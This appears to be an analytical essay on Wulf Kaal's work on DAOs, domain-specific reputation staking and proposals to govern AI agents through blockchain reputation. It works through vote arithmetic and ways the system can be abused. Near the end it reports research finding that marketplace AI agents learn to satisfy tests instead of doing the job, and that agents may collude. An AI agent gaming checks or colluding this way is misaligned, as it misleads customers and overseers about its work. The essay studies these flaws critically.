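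The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, required each member state to have at least one AI sandbox running by 2 August 2026. Spain started early and chose 12 projects for a pilot in 2025. The European Commission has since proposed loosening parts of the Act's timetable, and it is unclear how many member states had a working sandbox in late 2026.

No regulator appears to use venture funding as a formal trigger for new rules. The closest equivalent in the AI Act is its computing threshold, which is also a numerical early warning. Computing power is also an imperfect proxy, but it is some indication of what a model may be able to do, whereas funding reflects what investors hope to earn from it.

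### Companies, blockchain and coding lawyers

Fenwick, Kaal and Vermeulen also asked how technology changes the organisations that the law regulates. Their article on the "unmediated" and "tech-driven" governance of "today's winning companies" circulated in 2017 and appeared in the *New York University Journal of Law & Business* in 2020. They were more interested in how successful companies use technology to deal directly with investors, employees and customers than in company law's main concern, which is how shareholders and boards keep managers in check.

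Studying only successful companies makes it hard to tell why they succeeded, because failed companies may have done the same things. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX was also driven by technology and had few formal controls on its founder. It collapsed in late 2022, and a jury convicted the founder of fraud.

In *Why Blockchain Will Disrupt Corporate Organizations*, Kaal, Fenwick and Vermeulen looked for lessons in the earlier shift to digital business. A company needs managers partly to keep records, check that people have done their work, and release payments. If a shared record and smart contracts can do some of this, a group needs fewer managers. Kaal later took the idea much further with DAOs. The argument is more convincing for routine payments than for decisions that need judgment, since someone still has to decide whether the work was good.

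*Legal Education in the Blockchain Revolution* applied the same thinking to law schools. When part of an agreement is a computer program, a lawyer who can't read it has to trust the programmer's account of what it does. Kaal's "Coding for Lawyers" course makes most sense as a way to help lawyers question engineers, because one course won't make a lawyer a professional programmer. Fenwick and Vermeulen continued this work in a 2022 article, written with two colleagues, on teaching data protection law together with technology and design.

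## How would he govern AI through blockchain and reputation?

Kaal wants experts to judge AI work and, in doing so, to put at risk their reputation, which counts only in the field where they earned it. Smart contracts record the reputation scores and count the experts' votes, so no company or agency has to run the system. Kaal and the mathematician Craig Calcaterra first developed the idea for groups of people, and Kaal later applied it to AI.

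### From investment funds to DAOs

Kaal's blockchain work quickly moved beyond investment funds. His CV lists comparisons, published in 2018, of 100 crypto tokens and of how 25 jurisdictions regulated sales of new tokens. He also wrote with Calcaterra about settling disputes over crypto transactions.

The two circulated technical papers early that year. One proposed a way to choose who may add entries to a blockchain, and the other, written with Vlad Andrei, a way to measure domain-specific reputation among anonymous users. Nearly seven years later, Kaal still listed both as pending peer review. In May 2018, Calcaterra set out rules for governing a DAO in a paper of his own.

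Kaal and Calcaterra then wrote a book, *Decentralization*, which Kaal dates to 2020. According to the DAO Governance Wiki's *DAO Governance Framework project*, the book and the 2018 papers are the basis for an open software project that helps people set up DAOs.

In 2021 Kaal published a monograph on the "internal governance and external legal design" of DAOs. A DAO needs both because its members have to agree on how to make decisions and courts have to know whom to hold responsible. In November 2024, for example, a federal judge in California let a lawsuit proceed on the theory that the DAO behind Lido, a crypto service, was a general partnership, which would make some of its large investors personally liable for its debts.

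Kaal has since proposed DAOs for charity, code review and venture capital. He also surveyed the DAO market, with Josh Bykowski in 2023 and alone in 2024, and wrote a book chapter called "DAO Fallacies". Among outside researchers, Davó et al. (2025) estimate that DAOs managed $24 billion in February 2024, but call their record after a decade "mixed" because some celebrated platforms have disappeared.

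### How do members earn and lose reputation?

Many DAOs give votes to whoever holds their tokens, and anyone can buy tokens. In April 2022, an attacker borrowed enough crypto to control a vote at Beanstalk, a digital currency project. The attacker used the votes to approve a transfer of the project's funds, then repaid the loan in the same transaction.

Domain-specific reputation should prevent this, because members can't sell or give away their scores. DEVxDAO's *Reputation Verifiction Protocol*, a software page that closely follows the title of the February 2018 paper, lists the design's aims. They include keeping outside influence out of each field, rewarding ability over personal identity, and resisting Sybil attacks, in which one person opens multiple accounts to pose as different people.

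The rules appear in *dao spec*, a technical specification that draws on Calcaterra's May 2018 paper. It calls the score REP. A paid job goes through six steps:

1. A worker stakes some REP to show that they are available. Staking means putting it up at the risk of losing it.
2. A customer requests a job and pays a fee. A smart contract picks an available worker at random, with better odds for those who staked more.
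3. The worker does the job and posts evidence of it.
4. The system creates new REP in proportion to the fee, and stakes half of it for the work and half against.
5. Other members check the evidence and stake their own REP for or against.
6. The winning side takes what the losing side staked. All members then share the customer's fee in proportion to their REP.

Three formulas govern the vote:

- New REP = fee × minting ratio.
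- The vote counts only if (REP staked for + REP staked against) ÷ all REP reaches a quorum, which should be at least about one tenth.
- The work passes if REP staked for ÷ (REP staked for + REP staked against) reaches a set share.

Suppose a group of security experts holds 900 REP. A customer pays $100 to have some code checked, and the minting ratio is 1, so the system creates 100 REP. A simple majority vote is enough to pass, and losers forfeit their whole stake.

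| | REP staked | Side | REP after the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker | 50 | For | 150 |
| Approving members | 100 | For | 150 |
| Dissenting members | 50 | Against | 0 |
| New REP, first half | 50 | For | Goes to the worker |
| New REP, second half | 50 | Against | Goes to the winners |

The stakes add up to 300 of 1,000 REP, which meets the quorum, and two thirds of that is staked in favour of the work. The winners divide the 100 REP staked against it. The worker gets half, because half of the winning stake was in the worker's name.

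The worker now holds 15% of all REP and so receives $15 of the $100 fee. The rest of the pay comes from later fees, but the worker's share of those shrinks as the group creates REP for other jobs. This arrangement is meant to make workers care about the group's future, though someone with rent to pay may prefer $100 today.

If the members had rejected the work, the worker would have lost the 50 REP and gained nothing. The customer would still have paid, because the fee goes to the members either way and the specification has no refund step. Customers are asked whether they approve of the work, but the members' vote decides. A group that treats customers badly should eventually run out of them, but that wouldn't help the first customers it treated badly.

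The bigger problem is how the system rewards the members who judge work. They gain REP by voting with the majority, so they have an incentive to guess how the others will vote. Usually the obvious guess is that good work will pass and bad work will fail. But a member who votes against work because of a subtle flaw that everyone else missed loses their stake, even though they were right.

Members can correct such mistakes later by approving a new post in the group's records that cites the earlier post negatively and takes back REP the earlier post's author earned from it. But they have to notice the mistake first, and the correction doesn't automatically compensate the dissenter.

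Members can also change the rules, which applies Kaal's older idea of dynamic regulation within the organisation. Members holding a tenth of all REP must first register that they know of a proposal. It must then win three votes, each with a two-thirds majority and half of all REP taking part. The losing side risks nothing in the first vote, 1% of its stake in the second and all of it in the third. Members can therefore use the first two votes to find out where others stand at little risk, and a minority has good reason to abstain from the third.

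### Can money still buy influence?

Nobody can buy REP from another member, but people can pay to create it. DAO Governance Wiki's *DGF workflow* describes how a newcomer joins by posting in the records and paying a fee, after which the members vote on whether to approve. This improves on tokens because the group can refuse.

The protection is weaker against members with more REP, because inflating their reputation costs them less. Anyone may start a vote and attach a fee to it, so a member can pay for their own fake job. All members share the fee in proportion to their REP, so the member gets part of it back. Someone with 1% of the REP who pays $1,000 recovers about $10, while someone with half of it recovers about $500 and also has a good chance of winning the vote.

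Members may also let another account stake REP on their behalf. This is convenient for people who don't want to vote on every job, but they could also use it to rent out their influence without transferring their REP.

How much a unit of REP earns also depends on when it was created. If REP never expires, fees stay steady and the minting ratio is *m*, a unit created in year *s* has earned ln(*t*/*s*) ÷ *m* dollars by year *t*. With a ratio of 1, a unit created at the end of the first year has earned about $2.30 by the end of the tenth, while one created at the end of the fifth has earned about $0.69, although each worker brought in a dollar. DAO Governance Wiki's *Reputation tokenomics* acknowledges this advantage for early members and suggests making REP expire. With a fixed lifetime, steady fees and the same ratio, a unit created after the first units have begun to expire earns about a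 dollar in total. Earlier units still earn more, because fewer others share the fees with them.

The wiki also describes an optional market where departing members can exchange their REP for bonds, but it warns that the group can no longer penalise anyone who has cashed out. A member could therefore build a good reputation, cheat once on a large job, and leave before anybody noticed.

### The AI papers

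Kaal's first AI paper was "How Decentralized Systems Can Upgrade AI" in 2021. *Decentralized Governance to Optimize Human Output Datasets for AI Learning* (Kaal, 2024) covers the human-made data that models learn from. "AI Governance" followed in April 2024, "How AI Models are Optimized Through Web3 Governance" in June, and "AI Governance Via Web3 Reputation System" in August. Web3 refers to online services built on blockchains.

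The mechanism is probably easiest to use for training data. Suppose a company wants 10,000 good answers to questions about heart disease. Cardiologists could write them, and other cardiologists could stake their reputation on whether each answer was right. A doctor's reputation in dermatology wouldn't count. Unlike anonymous workers paid by the piece, the cardiologists would have something to lose.

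But every vote on a blockchain carries a network fee, and 10,000 votes would be expensive. The specification therefore bundles many pieces of work into one vote. Members then have to approve or reject the whole bundle, so a few bad answers could easily get through with the good ones.

Governing a finished model is harder. Participants in a reputation system can judge how the model behaves, but the company that runs it has to act on their judgment. A reputation score only constrains people and agents who need it to get work. That may be enough for a marketplace of AI agents, but it would do little about a developer who sells elsewhere or a criminal who doesn't care about the score.

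Many harms from AI also fall on outsiders. If a customer orders a million persuasive spam messages and the agent writes them well, the customer is happy and every member gets a share of the fee. According to the DAO Governance Wiki, no real organisation can avoid such side effects entirely, and each DAO should watch for them and take responsibility. Its *DAO Governance Framework* lists AI governance among the possible uses of the system but offers no separate design for it.

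Ordinary law could cover some of what reputation misses. In January 2026 Kaal, Stephan D. Meyer and the Swiss law professor Andreas Furrer proposed a Universal Digital Law Codex, a first draft of common legal rules for smart contracts, digital assets and AI. They reject the idea that "code is law", meaning that whatever a program does is final. The Codex would set minimum legal requirements that fit both common law countries, such as the United States, and civil law countries, such as Germany. It would also include compliance rules that can change over time and a decentralised way to settle disputes.

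This is a sensible correction to the earlier designs, because a victim of a faulty agent needs compensation, which taking away the agent's score doesn't provide. But a draft code binds nobody until legislatures adopt it or the parties write it into their contracts, and the people most likely to do so voluntarily already intend to behave well.

Kaal's newest work gives AI agents a larger role. The University of St. Thomas profile describes three ideas:

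- An "agentic reputation substrate" would let agents hold one another accountable as they work together.
- "Governance as a product" is a model that gives weight to reputation.
- "Possibility loops" let agents come up with a new economic activity, check it, carry it out and improve it.

In the cardiology example, people judge what goes into an AI system, but here agents would judge each other. An agent might propose a cheaper way to ship goods, other agents would vet the plan, one would carry it out, and all would learn from the result. That could be much faster than waiting for a panel of people, an advantage if agents make thousands of deals an hour.

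All three are best treated as designs for now. The university calls the substrate "proposed". It also says that Kaal's recent work includes the "empirical study" of working systems, but it identifies no experiment and gives no results. Programmers have built a prototype of the older reputation system, according to *dao spec*. A prototype can show that the rules run as code, but researchers would need participants who try to cheat to find out whether the rules keep people honest.

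### What happens when the members are AI agents?

*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), an existing draft standard for the Ethereum blockchain, gives some idea of how such a system might work. It lets agents find and assess other agents they don't know through three public registries, one each for identities, feedback and checks on agents' work.

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) was the first empirical study of it, by a team that included researchers from Imperial College London, the Australian science agency CSIRO and the University of Manchester. According to a summary in SENTINEL's *Technical Whitepaper*, between 59% and 91% of reviewers on three blockchains behaved like coordinated fake accounts. Once the researchers removed the suspicious feedback, up to 86.8% of the rated agents had no valid feedback left. SENTINEL offers a rival trust service,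 so it has an interest in stressing the worst figures, but even by the lowest figure, most reviewers looked fake.

Calcaterra and Kaal's design should resist this attack better. It creates no REP without a fee, and it counts REP instead of accounts, so a person who splits 100 REP among 50 accounts gains no votes. *SoK* (2026), a survey of economic infrastructure for agents, makes the same point about Kleros, an online arbitration service that selects jurors according to their stake. The DAO Governance Wiki concedes that reputation without money behind it is easy to manipulate, for example with fake accounts that cite each other's posts.

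However, stakes don't stop accounts from working together. With a quorum of one tenth, a group that holds a tenth of all REP can approve its own work when nobody else votes. AI agents don't tire of voting, which should increase turnout. But if most of them run on the same model, they will tend to miss the same mistakes, so their combined votes may provide little more information than a single vote.

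Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026), in *Dissociative Identity*, object to giving language model agents a reputation, in Kaal's system or any other. The paper explains that reputation among people helps others decide whom to trust and corrects behaviour, because people want to keep a good name. Both functions assume that the same individual will still be there later and minds being punished.

An agent's account can stay the same while its owner replaces the model, rewrites its instructions or wipes its memory. The old version's score is then a poor guide to how the new one will behave. A penalty also won't deter the new version unless someone has trained or instructed it to protect its score.

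The natural reply is to punish the owner. A company that puts up the REP and collects the fees loses money when its agent cheats, and it can fix or retire the agent. This answers the point about punishment fairly well but does less for the point about continuity, since the company may change its agent for good reasons and customers still won't know how the new version behaves. The group could reduce an agent's score after each major change if it knew about the change.

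The reply is also hard to reconcile with the original design, which set out to measure reputation among anonymous users. If nobody knows who owns an agent, the owner can abandon a ruined account and open another. The owner would have to pay the joining fee again and slowly rebuild a reputation, but that may not deter someone who could gain enough by cheating.

Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *AgentReputation*, are more hopeful. They studied marketplaces where agents fix bugs and check software for security flaws, and found three faults in existing reputation systems. Kaal's design deals with one of them quite well:

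- **Skill in one kind of task doesn't reliably carry over to another.** Separate scores for separate fields are the obvious remedy, as long as the fields are narrow. An agent that is good at fixing web pages may be poor at finding security holes, although both count as programming.
- **Agents learn to satisfy the test instead of doing the job.** Staking could make this worse, because an agent earns most by producing whatever the judges tend to approve.
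- **Some checks are much stricter than others.** An automatic check may take a second and an expert review a week. REP depends on the fee, so two $100 jobs create the same amount even if one received hardly any scrutiny.

Chishti and colleagues propose their own decentralised system, which keeps the work, the scoring and the permanent record in separate layers. So they share Kaal's aim but object to how people have pursued it.

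Other researchers have begun to test such systems against cheating. Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, built Cairn, a platform where agents rate the tools, data and services they use. Cairn gives recent ratings more weight and treats scores based on few ratings cautiously. The team simulated raters who lied, colluded or hid bad behaviour behind good, and also tested the platform with agents in actual use. Kaal's design needs the same tests, plus tests with agents that pay for their own fake jobs, agents that cash out before anyone catches them, and groups of agents that all run on the same model.
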